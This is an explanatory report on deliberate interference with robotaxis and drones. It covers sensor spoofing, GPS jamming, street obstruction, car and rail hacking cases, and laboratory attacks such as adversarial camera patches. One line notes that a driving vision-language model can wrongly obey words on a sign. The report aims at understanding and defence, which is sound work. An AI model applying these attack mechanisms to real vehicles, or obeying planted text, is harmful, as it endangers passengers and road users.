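# Hostile interference with self-driving cars and drones: attacks, earlier experience and defences

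## How self-driving cars and drones work, and who interferes with them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from sensors. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. An autonomous drone flies a route in much the same way, with no pilot on board and often nobody controlling it from the ground. Both cars and drones operate in public places, where some people interfere with them. Interference is any deliberate act by an outsider that makes a vehicle stop, stray, crash or fail at its task. Some of the best-known acts against robotaxis in service required only a traffic cone, though researchers have also built dozens of technically demanding attacks.

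Opportunities for interference have grown with the fleets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, an act that affected one ride in 100,000 would happen about fifteen times a month in California alone. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The drone operator Zipline made more than a million deliveries around Dallas-Fort Worth between January and early November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*).

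### One obstacle, from sensor to brake

When a cyclist rolls out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead of a robotaxi, the car's cameras, LiDAR and radar each detect the cyclist by measuring a different physical quantity. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe these measurements in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that organises earlier work).

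A camera records light as a flat image. A neural network, which is software that has learned from examples, detects objects in the image, such as a cyclist, and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and capture enough detail to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but they do not measure distance directly and perform poorly in low light.

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a cyclist 30 metres away arrives about 200 nanoseconds after the pulse left. Many echoes together form a cloud of 3D points, in which the cyclist is a cluster with a definite position and size. Because LiDAR relies on timing, a pulse from somebody else's laser can pass for an echo if it arrives at the right moment.

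Radar sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. The outgoing frequency keeps rising while the wave travels to an object and back, so the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies grows with the object's distance. The same processing also measures how fast an object such as a cyclist is moving towards or away from the car. Radar works in fog and rain but produces a coarse picture.

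The software also has to work out where the car is. A satellite navigation (e.g. GPS) receiver calculates the car's position from the timing of signals from several satellites. When those signals are lost, the software updates the position using an inertial sensor, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation, but the error grows over time. Because the car has to stay in its lane, the software usually checks both position estimates against a detailed map. If the car's position is wrong, the software also misplaces every other object on the road, because it uses that position to locate them.

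Sensor fusion combines the sensors' outputs into one estimate. In early fusion, the software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and analyses the two together, which requires precise calibration. In late fusion, the software detects objects separately in each sensor's data, marks them with boxes, and then matches the boxes. To compare a LiDAR box with a camera box, it projects the LiDAR box into the image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the ratio exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the boxes as one object, such as a cyclist.

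This redundancy makes many attacks fail. If an attacker makes the cyclist vanish from the LiDAR point cloud, the camera may still detect the cyclist, and the car still brakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against a system with fusion, which leaves a large gap in the laboratory evidence. Fusion would not necessarily have stopped the other 55, because an attacker who corrupts whichever sensor dominates the combined estimate can still bias the result. Khan and colleagues also treat the matching rule itself as a new point of failure.

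Tracking comes next. The software links the cyclist's detections from one frame to the next, commonly with a Kalman filter, a method that predicts where the object should be and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the residual, and K is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the system relies on the measurement. If K is 0.2 and a false signal shifts the cyclist's measured position by 5 metres in a single frame, the estimate moves by 1 metre, and true readings in the following frames pull it back. If the false signal persists for ten frames, the error climbs to about 4.5 metres. Real filters recompute K at every step and track speed as well as position, but a sustained error still shifts their estimates more than a brief one. Trackers also tolerate a few missed detections. Hiding attacks, which make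 a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the vehicle detect something that is not there, therefore have to work frame after frame. Doing this against a moving car is much harder than fooling one image.

Prediction software then extends the cyclist's track into the near future, which can enlarge a small error. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who creates a false vehicle at medium range, where LiDAR is easier to deceive than close to the car. If the false vehicle appears to move, the software may predict that it will enter the car's path, causing the car to brake hard. The effect depends heavily on the product. Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths tracks before predicting from them and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Tests on a simplified research system without these precautions can exaggerate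 what an attack would do on the road.

Finally, the planner chooses a path and speed, here a firm stop short of the cyclist, and the controller turns that choice into brake commands.

Current robotaxis keep this order but separate the stages less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a slower one that works alongside it and handles rare scenes. The slower component is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. If a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, it can prompt the car to turn round. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and generate a trajectory, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. Waymo (2026) still described this division in August. The fast component would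 handle the cyclist. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave almost the same example, an object emerging from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter". Zhang and colleagues left systems built on such large general models out of their survey. Their account of how errors travel fits a Waymo car only approximately, though Waymo's model still produces explicit objects and road features for the checking layer to use.

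### How a drone differs

A drone follows the same sequence of sensing, positioning, planning and control as a self-driving car, but it cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car can by braking. A drone with several rotors stays level only because its controller keeps adjusting their speeds, using readings from the inertial sensor. In PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller, the innermost loop runs 400 times a second, while the loops that follow the planned path run at 100 to 250 times a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. False motion readings can therefore destabilise the drone before slower checks on its surroundings can help. As a partial defence, some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so that one sound does not disturb them all equally.

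Outdoors, a drone depends on satellite navigation to find its position, and it rarely has lane markings and a detailed street map to check against, as a car does. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming is cruder and drowns out the signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. According to *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), GPS is easy to spoof because its signal is not authenticated, so a receiver that picks up a stronger counterfeit has no built-in way to tell who sent it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that modern vehicles reduce the effect of a counterfeit by combining satellite positions with inertial, LiDAR and camera estimates, and that attackers can often control the position error only to within metres.

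Many drones also keep a radio link to a ground station, which they use to receive commands and send back their position or video. Depending on its settings, a drone that loses the link may continue its mission, hover, land or fly back to its starting point. An outsider who knows the setting can trigger that response by disrupting the link.

### Stopping, and asking for help

A driverless vehicle needs a rule for when it cannot go on. Engineers call the resulting state the minimal risk condition, which Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains as basically the place where a vehicle stops when it cannot or should not continue the trip, together with what it does while stopped. A minimal-risk stop is the halt that brings the vehicle there, and its form depends on the setting. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car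 on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with damaged forward LiDAR might halt on the spot. The risk is minimal only relative to the alternatives, so a halted shuttle may be the least bad option for its passengers and still block an ambulance.

A robotaxi that is stuck or unsure can request advice from remote staff, which is known as remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that its specialists can offer information but cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that a truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. In its reply to the same inquiry, published alongside Aurora's, Waymo describes encrypted connections on which the vehicle and support system verify each other, and says its cars look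 for a place to pull over if contact fails. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty at any one time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio works because requests are short and scattered. If many cars requested help at once, because of a power cut or a coordinated prank, they would presumably have to queue.

The advice-only arrangement also means that, in most designs, an intruder in the assistance system could mislead a car but not drive it. Two facts weaken this protection a little. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Tesla's staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. It also cites federal crash investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote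 agent, although the companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice.

### Three routes of interference

An outsider can deceive the sensors, break into the software or its links, or use the vehicle's correct behaviour against it.

An attacker who deceives the sensors corrupts the data the software uses without altering the software itself. Xu and colleagues separate false readings about the vehicle, such as its position or rotation, from false readings about its surroundings, such as an obstacle or a lane line. A false rotation can destabilise a drone directly, a false position can gradually lead a car to the wrong destination, and a false obstacle can make it brake. These effects depend on the error persisting through sensor fusion, tracking and planning, so testing an attack on a sensor or a model alone gives weaker evidence of its effect than testing it on a whole vehicle.

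Attackers can also break into the vehicle's own computers, the servers that manage the fleet, the customer's app or the radio link, without using false light or sound. One flaw in a shared server can expose thousands of vehicles, whereas a laser or a sticker affects only those within range. The surveys by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both exclude network attacks. Evidence on these attacks comes from other publications, mostly reports of flaws that researchers disclosed so that companies could fix them.

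The remaining method exploits the vehicle's caution. A robotaxi must stop for a person standing in front of it, so anyone who knows this can hold it there. The sensor readings are correct and the software works as its engineers intended. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wan and others, who searched systematically for positions where an ordinary object makes the planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. The usual result is denial of service, meaning that the vehicle is unavailable although nobody has taken control of it. This is hard to fix because a car that pushed past people obstructing it would also push past people in trouble. Companies can refine how the software decides when to stop, for instance by having it recognise a harmless object on the bonnet, but they cannot remove the caution.

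Some acts of interference combine routes. Spoofed satellite signals can make a drone register its position as inside a no-fly zone, and the drone then lands because its rules require it to. A written sign also combines routes when a vision-language model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as an instruction it should follow.

### Who interferes, and what anonymity changes

The people who use these routes have little in common. The profiles below are inferred from what each kind of act requires, not from counts of offenders.

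| Actor | Motive | Skill | Access | Risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, an audience | Low | The street | Moderate; cameras on the vehicle, and boasting afterwards |
| Protester | Publicity, a change of policy | Low | The street | High if acting openly, lower behind a mask |
| Aggrieved worker | Lost income, a dispute with an employer | Low for a rival driver, high for a former engineer | The street, or inside knowledge and passwords | High for an insider, since few people had the access |
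| Thief | Cargo, parts, the vehicle | Low to moderate | The street or the landing site | Moderate; must stay until the theft is done |
| Researcher | Knowledge, reputation, safer products | High | Usually a test vehicle or own account | Hardly applies; publishes under a real name |
| State | Military, intelligence or political advantage | High | Strong transmitters, networks, suppliers | Low for the individual operator |

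Xu and colleagues graded spoofing methods by cost, working distance and whether the attacker must actively expose himself. Stickers were in the cheapest class, under 100 dollars, and keep working after the person who placed them has left. Projecting laser pulses at a LiDAR was in the most expensive class, above 1,000 dollars, and somebody has to operate the equipment while the vehicle is in range. For a person who mainly wants to avoid capture, the more technically advanced method can therefore be the worse choice. This partly explains why interference on the street looks so little like laboratory experiments.

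An anonymous actor is a person who interferes without being identified at the time, whatever the motive. Anonymity weakens deterrence by lowering the expected penalty. If the fine is 1,000 dollars and one offender in a hundred is identified, the expected fine is 10 dollars per act. Raising the fine tenfold has the same effect on that figure as identifying one offender in ten, and a prankster may not know about the fine.

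Before asking who interfered with a vehicle, the operator has to settle whether anyone did. Zhang and colleagues' lowest grade of attack intensity covers errors that nobody can distinguish from ordinary faults. From inside the drone, a jammed satellite receiver looks much like one with a damaged antenna. Obstruction in the street is easier to recognise, and a robotaxi's cameras will probably have filmed it, but footage of a masked stranger may not be enough to identify the person. Some recorded failures that remain unexplained may therefore be the result of interference, but no one can tell how many from the records alone.

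Someone who interferes with a self-driving car or drone and is not identified can do it again the next day. The operator cannot act against an unknown person and can only change the route, the software or the hours of service. But each repeat is another chance to be identified. If that chance is 5 per cent each time, and each act is independent, a person who interferes twenty times has about a 36 per cent chance of remaining unknown. The risk does not build up in this way when twenty different people each act once after watching the same video, and identifying one of them does not stop the other nineteen.

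## What happened to earlier cars, control systems, trains and aircraft

People interfered with cars, sewage pumps, trains and airliners long before robotaxis existed. Unlike laboratory experiments, these cases involve real offenders whose motives, mistakes and punishments are on record. They also show how persistent an offender can be. In 2000 a man in Queensland, Australia, attacked the same sewage system at least 46 times before police caught him.

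### A sewage system with an open radio network

Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct the Queensland case from court papers and engineers' accounts. Maroochy Shire had 142 sewage pumping stations, each with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps and sent alarms to a central computer by two-way radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January. He then drove around the district with a laptop, a radio and a pumping-station computer that belonged to his former employer. The network could not check who sent a message, so he could make his computer pass for any station by giving it that station's number.

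Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. The council suspected faults in the new system, but the problems continued after Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the engineers had little idea what was happening because the system kept no log. After they added one, an investigator named Yager traced the corrupt messages to station 14. He went there, found the equipment in order, and changed the station's number to 3, so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, after nearly two months of unexplained faults, the engineers confirmed that a person was causing them. Yager blocked the false messages for a time, but the intruder switched to another station number and the faults continued.

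The worst damage came after this discovery. On 26 March, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed while the central computer could not control the pumps and field workers were operating them by hand. The sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April, 38 days after the engineers had confirmed the attack, and found the equipment inside. Abrams and Weiss give two versions of the arrest. In their overview, a policeman happened to pull him over for a traffic violation, which would mean that luck ended the attacks. In their detailed narrative, he was already under surveillance.

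The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, monitoring, cleanup and extra security, and the contractor spent more than 500,000. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the number of faults did not return to normal until October, six months after the last intrusion.

A jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts, and he received a two-year sentence. Abrams and Weiss record his appeal as rejected, but the case history in Queensland Judgments shows that the appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence unchanged. At trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or council staff could have produced some of the messages. Engineers testified that a few of the suspicious messages came from technicians who were trying to undo the damage. The court therefore needed expert evidence to distinguish the attack from the repairs, even though there was a log, a seized laptop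 and a single suspect.

### Two hacked cars, one kept secret

In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to the internal network of a production car and showed that they could interfere with its engine and brakes. Critics replied that anyone with such access could cut the brake lines. The same group then looked for ways in that did not require touching the car. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues reported several, including mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's built-in mobile phone.

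The phone mattered most because it worked at any distance and, as the researchers noted, largely anonymously. The unit was supposed to check that calls came from the manufacturer's call centre, but programming errors let an impostor pass the check by calling enough times. Another error let the caller install software that could send commands over the car's internal network. The researchers tested this on complete vehicles. They sent one command to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded simultaneously. For safety, the command only made the cars' audio systems chime. In a separate test, the researchers remotely unlocked a car, started it and bypassed its anti-theft system, and an accomplice drove it a short way forwards and backwards. They knew of no such attack outside research.

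The researchers told General Motors and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in the spring of 2010, but did not name the car in public. WIRED identified it in 2015 as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and reported that GM had taken nearly five years to protect its vehicles fully. GM first tried a fix in the mobile network. From 2011, its carrier blocked the cars' data connections to unapproved servers, but the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 times the researchers restarted the car, for reasons they never fully understood. They repeated the attack for television in 2012 and again in late 2014. Between November 2014 and early 2015, GM sent a software update over the air to millions of cars, which the researchers had not known was possible on that equipment. UW CSE (2015), the University of Washington's computer science department, blamed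 the delay less on negligence than on the industry's lack of preparation for such problems.

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had also faced the objection that their attacks needed physical access, but they drew the opposite conclusion about secrecy. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) names their target, a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and explains how they reached it through its radio unit over the mobile network. They had already demonstrated the attack on a moving car for a magazine article. According to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the Jeep's transmission and later disabled its brakes, and it ended up in a ditch. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a public warning issued with NHTSA, gives more exact limits. The pair could shut down the engine, disable the brakes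 and steer at 5 to 10 miles per hour, and could work the door locks, turn signals and radio at any speed.

In its chronology, the manufacturer, FCA US (2015), traces the flaw to a communications port that was left open by mistake and accepted commands from unauthenticated senders. An outside security test found the vulnerability in January 2014, nine months before Valasek and Miller first wrote to the company. New cars began to receive corrections that July, but owners of earlier models had to wait until the company released an update on 16 July 2015. The article appeared on 21 July, and by 24 July the mobile carrier had closed the port across its network and the company had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. FCA US agreed to the recall at NHTSA's request but maintained that the flaw was not legally a safety defect.

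Publicity clearly hurried the recall. According to the FBI's warning, NHTSA considered an attack likely partly because the researchers planned to publish. But comparing the two cases is a poor test of publicity's effect, because they were five years apart and FCA US had its update ready before the article came out. By 2015 GM could fix a flaw in one of its phone apps in two days. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, told WIRED that publishing in 2010 might have helped attackers when GM was not ready to protect its drivers. He also said he would now reconsider the decision to shield a carmaker from public pressure.

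The carrier's block removed the long-range danger within days, but closing the short-range routes took longer because each recalled car needed new software. Owners could install it from a USB stick sent by post, download it themselves or get it from a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had remedied 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles, or 38 per cent, by its first return in October 2015. The share was 80 per cent by July 2016 and almost 99 per cent a year later.

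### Trams and trains stopped or diverted by false signals

In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, moved the points on the city's tram lines with a device adapted from a television remote control. The transport company's staff suspected an outsider almost at once, because a driver trying to turn right found the tram veering left. Its rear wagon derailed and hit a passing tram. iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system* reports that another derailment injured 12 passengers. Police questioned the boy, who confessed, and found the device at his home.

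The number of derailments he caused is less certain than most retellings suggest. Police spoke of four, but according to the police statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008), he admitted to three switchings, only one of which derailed a tram. He may have confessed to less than he did, or some of the derailments may have had other causes. The news reports also don't explain the mechanism in detail. In *Hacking Trains* (2008), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin infers that tram drivers normally set the points with infrared signals, which the boy had learned to copy. Such a system could not have told his signals from a driver's. The boy had trespassed in tram depots to gather information and equipment, which gave him some of the knowledge an employee would have.

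Fifteen years later, in August 2023, somebody attacked Poland's main railway in a similar way, using false radio commands to halt about 20 trains near Szczecin, in the north-west of the country. Further incidents followed over the next few days. The command, called radio-stop, belongs to an old analogue radio system and makes any train that receives it brake automatically, so that a driver or signaller who sees danger can stop every train nearby. It carries no proof of who sent it. Some of the false commands came with the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. The railway reported no injuries, and traffic resumed within hours.

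Within days, Polish police arrested two men, one of them reportedly a police officer, over false signals around Białystok, on the other side of the country from Szczecin. The arrests did not establish who had stopped the trains near Szczecin. The anthem suggested Russian involvement but did not prove it, since anyone can play a recording. The lasting remedy is digital railway radio with authentication. Poland was already installing it, but the work takes years because every train and every stretch of line needs new equipment.

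The Polish case comes closer to a robotaxi's weaknesses than either of the car hacks. The senders triggered an emergency stop without taking control of a train. Engineers had deliberately made the stop easy to trigger, because a delay in a real emergency would be worse than an occasional unnecessary stop.

### Strangers with lasers and jammers

Most people who shine lasers at aircraft have no plan and no connection with one another. A laser pointer's beam widens over distance and scatters in the cockpit window, so a dot that looks harmless on the ground can fill a pilot's view with glare during an approach. Pilots reported 9,723 strikes to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2021, 9,457 in 2022, 13,304 in 2023 and 12,840 in 2024. Some pilots have reported eye injuries, but no airliner is known to have crashed because of a laser strike. Airliners carry two pilots, so if a beam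 dazzles one, the other can usually fly.

Few people who point lasers at aircraft face any penalty. Federal figures published in 2014 gave 134 arrests and 80 convictions for 17,725 incidents between 2005 and 2013, or fewer than one arrest per hundred incidents. The offence is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the FAA can also impose a civil fine, with a maximum it has usually quoted as 11,000 dollars per strike. If that fine were imposed as often as arrests were made, about once in 132 incidents, the expected fine would be about 83 dollars per strike. Most of those caught were near a police helicopter, whose crew could see where the beam came from and direct officers there.

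Jamming can harm people the offender never had in mind. From 2009 the FAA was preparing a ground station at Newark airport, in New Jersey, that corrects small errors in GPS so that aircraft can use it for landing. The station kept briefly losing the GPS signal, and engineers traced the losses to jammers in vehicles on the motorway beside the airport. In August 2012 investigators from the Federal Communications Commission followed one jamming signal to a pickup truck, whose driver said he was hiding his movements from his employer. The commission proposed a fine of $31,875 the following year. His jammer might have gone unnoticed if his route had not passed a sensitive receiver. No aircraft was using the station for landing at the time, and its engineers later made it more tolerant of brief interference.

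State forces now cause satellite-navigation interference on a far larger scale, mainly around wars. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The International Air Transport Association found that the rate at which airliners lost GPS signals rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Most of these flights are affected only because they pass through an area where somebody is trying to confuse drones or missiles.

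A crew can usually handle a lost GPS signal more easily than a false one. An airliner that loses GPS can rely on its inertial sensors, radio beacons and headings from air traffic control. If it accepts a false position, the error can spread to other instruments, including the clock and the system that warns of high ground, which may sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely. Pilots learn to recognise these false warnings, and on some routes they disconnect GPS from the navigation computer before entering an affected area. However, they may also have to ignore or switch off a warning that would protect them on another flight.

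Airlines can also lack alternatives to GPS. In 2024, interference forced two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, to turn back because the airport's approach procedures relied on GPS. Finnair suspended the route for about a month, until the airport had an approach that did not require GPS.

### Car thefts that spread by video

Many Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the United States between about 2011 and 2022 had no immobiliser, the electronic lock that keeps an engine from starting without the right key. Car thieves in some places knew this before social media videos taught it to teenagers across the country. The insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft claims for the two makes rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. By February 2023 the US government had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. Most other manufacturers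 had long fitted immobilisers as standard, and theft claims for their cars did not rise comparably.

The companies then offered free software for about 8.3 million cars. It prevents the engine from starting, but only if the owner has locked the car with the remote key. When the institute compared cars in 2024, those with the update had 53 per cent fewer theft claims of all kinds and 64 per cent fewer thefts of the whole vehicle than those without it. Part of that difference may arise because owners who install an update also park more carefully. Vandalism claims were higher among the updated cars, presumably because thieves broke in before discovering that the method no longer worked. In December 2025, nearly three years after the software first became available, the companies agreed with 35 state attorneys general to offer a metal guard for the ignition as well.

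### Which lessons carry over

The attacks in Maroochy, Łódź and Szczecin were possible because the systems accepted commands from any sender, and Valasek and Miller got into the Jeep through a similarly open port. Authentication, which makes the sender prove its identity with a secret key, works for the links between a robotaxi and its operator because both ends belong to the same company. It does much less for sensors, because there is no sender to authenticate when a camera photographs a traffic cone or a LiDAR unit receives an echo from a wall. Authentication would not necessarily have stopped Boden either. He had a genuine pumping-station computer, and if it had held a valid key, the network would have accepted it until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled the key.

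Slow repair should be less of a problem for robotaxis than it was for earlier cars. The cars from GM, Jeep, Hyundai and Kia belonged to millions of separate owners, while a robotaxi company owns its fleet, can update it centrally and can keep an unsafe car in the depot. Known software flaws should last days or weeks in a robotaxi fleet, compared with years in private cars. Flaws disclosed in connected cars since 2024 show that private owners still face slow repair. Central repair has its own risk, because a company may wrongly believe that it has fixed every car. GM's network block illustrates this risk. If a similar block failed on one restart in ten across Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars, about 400 would be exposed at any one time, and the company might not know which. Updates also cannot repair a weakness in the physics of a sensor, or in satellite signals that the operator does not control.

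Whether an attack is imitated seems to depend more on how hard it is to copy than on whether the method is public. The Jeep research was public, detailed and famous, but no confirmed copy followed. It had taken two specialists months, and the carrier had closed the long-range route by the time their paper came out. The method for stealing a Kia was also public, but it took a teenager only minutes, and it spread. For driverless vehicles, this suggests that simple obstruction, which anyone can film and repeat, is a greater concern than published laboratory attacks with lasers and antennas. The comparison would be misleading if software could do the difficult part, since the Jeep method was hard only for people who had to work it out themselves. A manufacturer can also end a craze for stealing cars by fitting a lock, but it can't end obstruction that way, because a robotaxi has to keep stopping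 for people.

Boden's case is the standard warning about insiders, and deservedly so, because he probably knew the system in more detail than the council's own technicians did. The other offenders here held no special position, apart perhaps from the Polish police officer, who did not need one to send a radio-stop. Inside knowledge matters most for attacks on software and networks, where a former engineer may still have passwords or know which alarm nobody watches. It is little help to someone who blocks a car by standing in front of it. A robotaxi company can reduce the insider risk by cancelling access on the day somebody leaves and by logging every command, which Maroochy did not do. Even then, a former employee will still know how the vehicles behave.

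Deterrence was weak in nearly every case, but for different reasons. People who shine lasers usually escape because nobody sees them. The driver near Newark did not expect to harm anyone, so he probably would not have considered a heavier penalty for disturbing an airport. A state that jams navigation in wartime can hardly be fined. Where investigators did identify somebody, they relied heavily on physical evidence, such as a radio in a car, a device in a boy's home or a signal that led to a truck. An intruder on the mobile network, like the one Checkoway and colleagues described, would leave no such evidence near the vehicle. Somebody who blocks a robotaxi in the street is much easier to identify, because the car is covered in cameras. Deterrence may therefore work better against street pranks than it has against lasers, provided that police follow up the footage, but worse against remote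 intrusion.

### When nobody is on board to take over

People prevented much of the harm these incidents could have caused. Pilots recognised a false warning and flew on by other instruments. A tram driver noticed the wrong turn, and technicians drove out to sewage pumps and worked them by hand. A robotaxi may carry a passenger, who might see that something is wrong but cannot drive, and a delivery drone carries nobody. Software or someone watching remotely must then notice the attack, and both may be relying on the same corrupted data.

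The older cases also show that human backup has limits. A driver can do little by taking over a car whose brakes have been disabled. In Maroochy, the staff who ran the pumps by hand could not keep up with 142 stations, and sewage overflowed. Remote assistance for robotaxis has the same weakness when many cars need help at once.

Self-driving cars usually rely on a minimal-risk stop in place of a human. Nobody was hurt when the Polish trains stopped, partly because railway signals keep other trains away from one that has halted. Roads have no equivalent protection, so a robotaxi that stops in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to notice. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption also succeeds once the vehicle stops. A drone in flight cannot make such a stop, and unlike an airliner it generally has no ground beacons to fall back on and no controller to ask for a heading.

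Automation also changes what an intruder could do. Valasek and Miller point out that steering by computer command became possible only because carmakers added features, such as automatic parking, that required the steering unit to accept such commands. On the Jeep, this worked only at low speed. Software steers and brakes a self-driving car at every speed, so an intruder who could send those commands would not face the same limit unless engineers had built in a separate one.

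Some of the change is for the better. A driverless car has no driver for a laser to dazzle or startle into a bad decision, although the beam may still blind a camera. The vehicle also records its sensor readings and commands throughout the trip, so a robotaxi company has a log from the first day. In Queensland, Yager had to build one before he could start looking for his intruder. His investigation took nearly two months, and a similar one might now take hours.

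### What the records leave out

A case enters the record only if somebody notices a fault, suspects that a person caused it, investigates and publishes the findings. Many cases must go unrecorded, partly because companies have reasons not to disclose them. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only malicious incidents that were documented and disclosed, and found that no comprehensive public collection existed even for a sector as old as water supply. Recorded offenders are therefore likely to be the careless, persistent or unlucky ones, and counting them cannot show how often skilled people succeed unnoticed.

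Publicity can also lead people to blame hackers for ordinary faults. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's inquiry into the Jeep flaw, lists 30 reports from owners who thought that hackers might have caused a theft or a malfunction. Twenty-six of them arrived after the magazine article. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning, and none involved the steering or braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated. NHTSA confirmed no hacking. Laser reports have a similar problem, since a rising count may reflect more lasers, more flights or pilots who are more willing to report.

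A lack of confirmed attacks is some evidence that few or none occurred, but its strength depends on who was looking for them. FCA US wrote in July 2015 that it knew of no real-world case of unauthorised remote access to its vehicles. NHTSA's later review gives that statement some support, though it relied on owners and the company to report anything strange. Savage likewise had seen no sign in five years that anyone else had found the GM flaw, but added that a state's hackers could have used it without being detected. At Maroochy, the engineers saw the faults but at first blamed the installation, and they might never have changed their minds if Boden had stopped after a few weeks.

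## Laboratory experiments on sensors

Unlike the engineers at Maroochy, laboratory researchers know when an attack is taking place because they carry it out themselves. They repeat the attack and usually report its success rate, the share of trials in which it had the intended effect. A high rate can mean very different things because some researchers test only a model on recorded data, others test a real sensor on a bench, and a few test a whole moving vehicle.

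### What turns a sensor error into harm

Zhang and colleagues traced how an error in one sensor would have to pass through the software to affect the brakes or steering for each attack in their review. Whether it does depends largely on how precise and continuous the attack is and how close to the vehicle the error appears.

Precision is how well the attacker can control the error. An attacker who can only scatter random points through a LiDAR scan has far less precision than one who can put a false car in a chosen lane. Weather, lighting and not knowing the vehicle's exact equipment all reduce precision.

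Continuity is an attack's ability to keep the error going from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues rate it no higher than medium if the attack fails in more than one frame in ten. If each frame is independent, an attack that succeeds in 90 per cent of frames has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in ten consecutive frames. The vehicle's tracker fills gaps between detections, so it may keep tracking a false car that appears intermittently, but it may also keep tracking a real car that the attacker has hidden in most frames. Hiding attacks therefore tend to need more continuity than appearing attacks.

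A false car 5 metres ahead forces an emergency stop, whereas one 60 metres ahead leaves the software time to check further sensor readings. But nearby objects are the hardest to fake because they fill more of the camera image and return more LiDAR points. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a vehicle that has a modern LiDAR and a robust detector.

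The most harmful sensor errors are often the hardest to produce, which probably partly explains why recorded attacks differ from laboratory ones. A person can obstruct a robotaxi precisely, continuously and at close range by standing in front of it, without any equipment.

### Cameras

A neural network that recognises objects relies partly on patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how changing each part of an image would alter the network's confidence score. The attacker then adjusts a printed pattern, or patch, until the score falls below the detection threshold or a wrong label scores highest. This is called a white-box attack because the attacker has full knowledge of the target system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the system's internals and may have to design the patch on a similar network and hope that it also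 works on the target.

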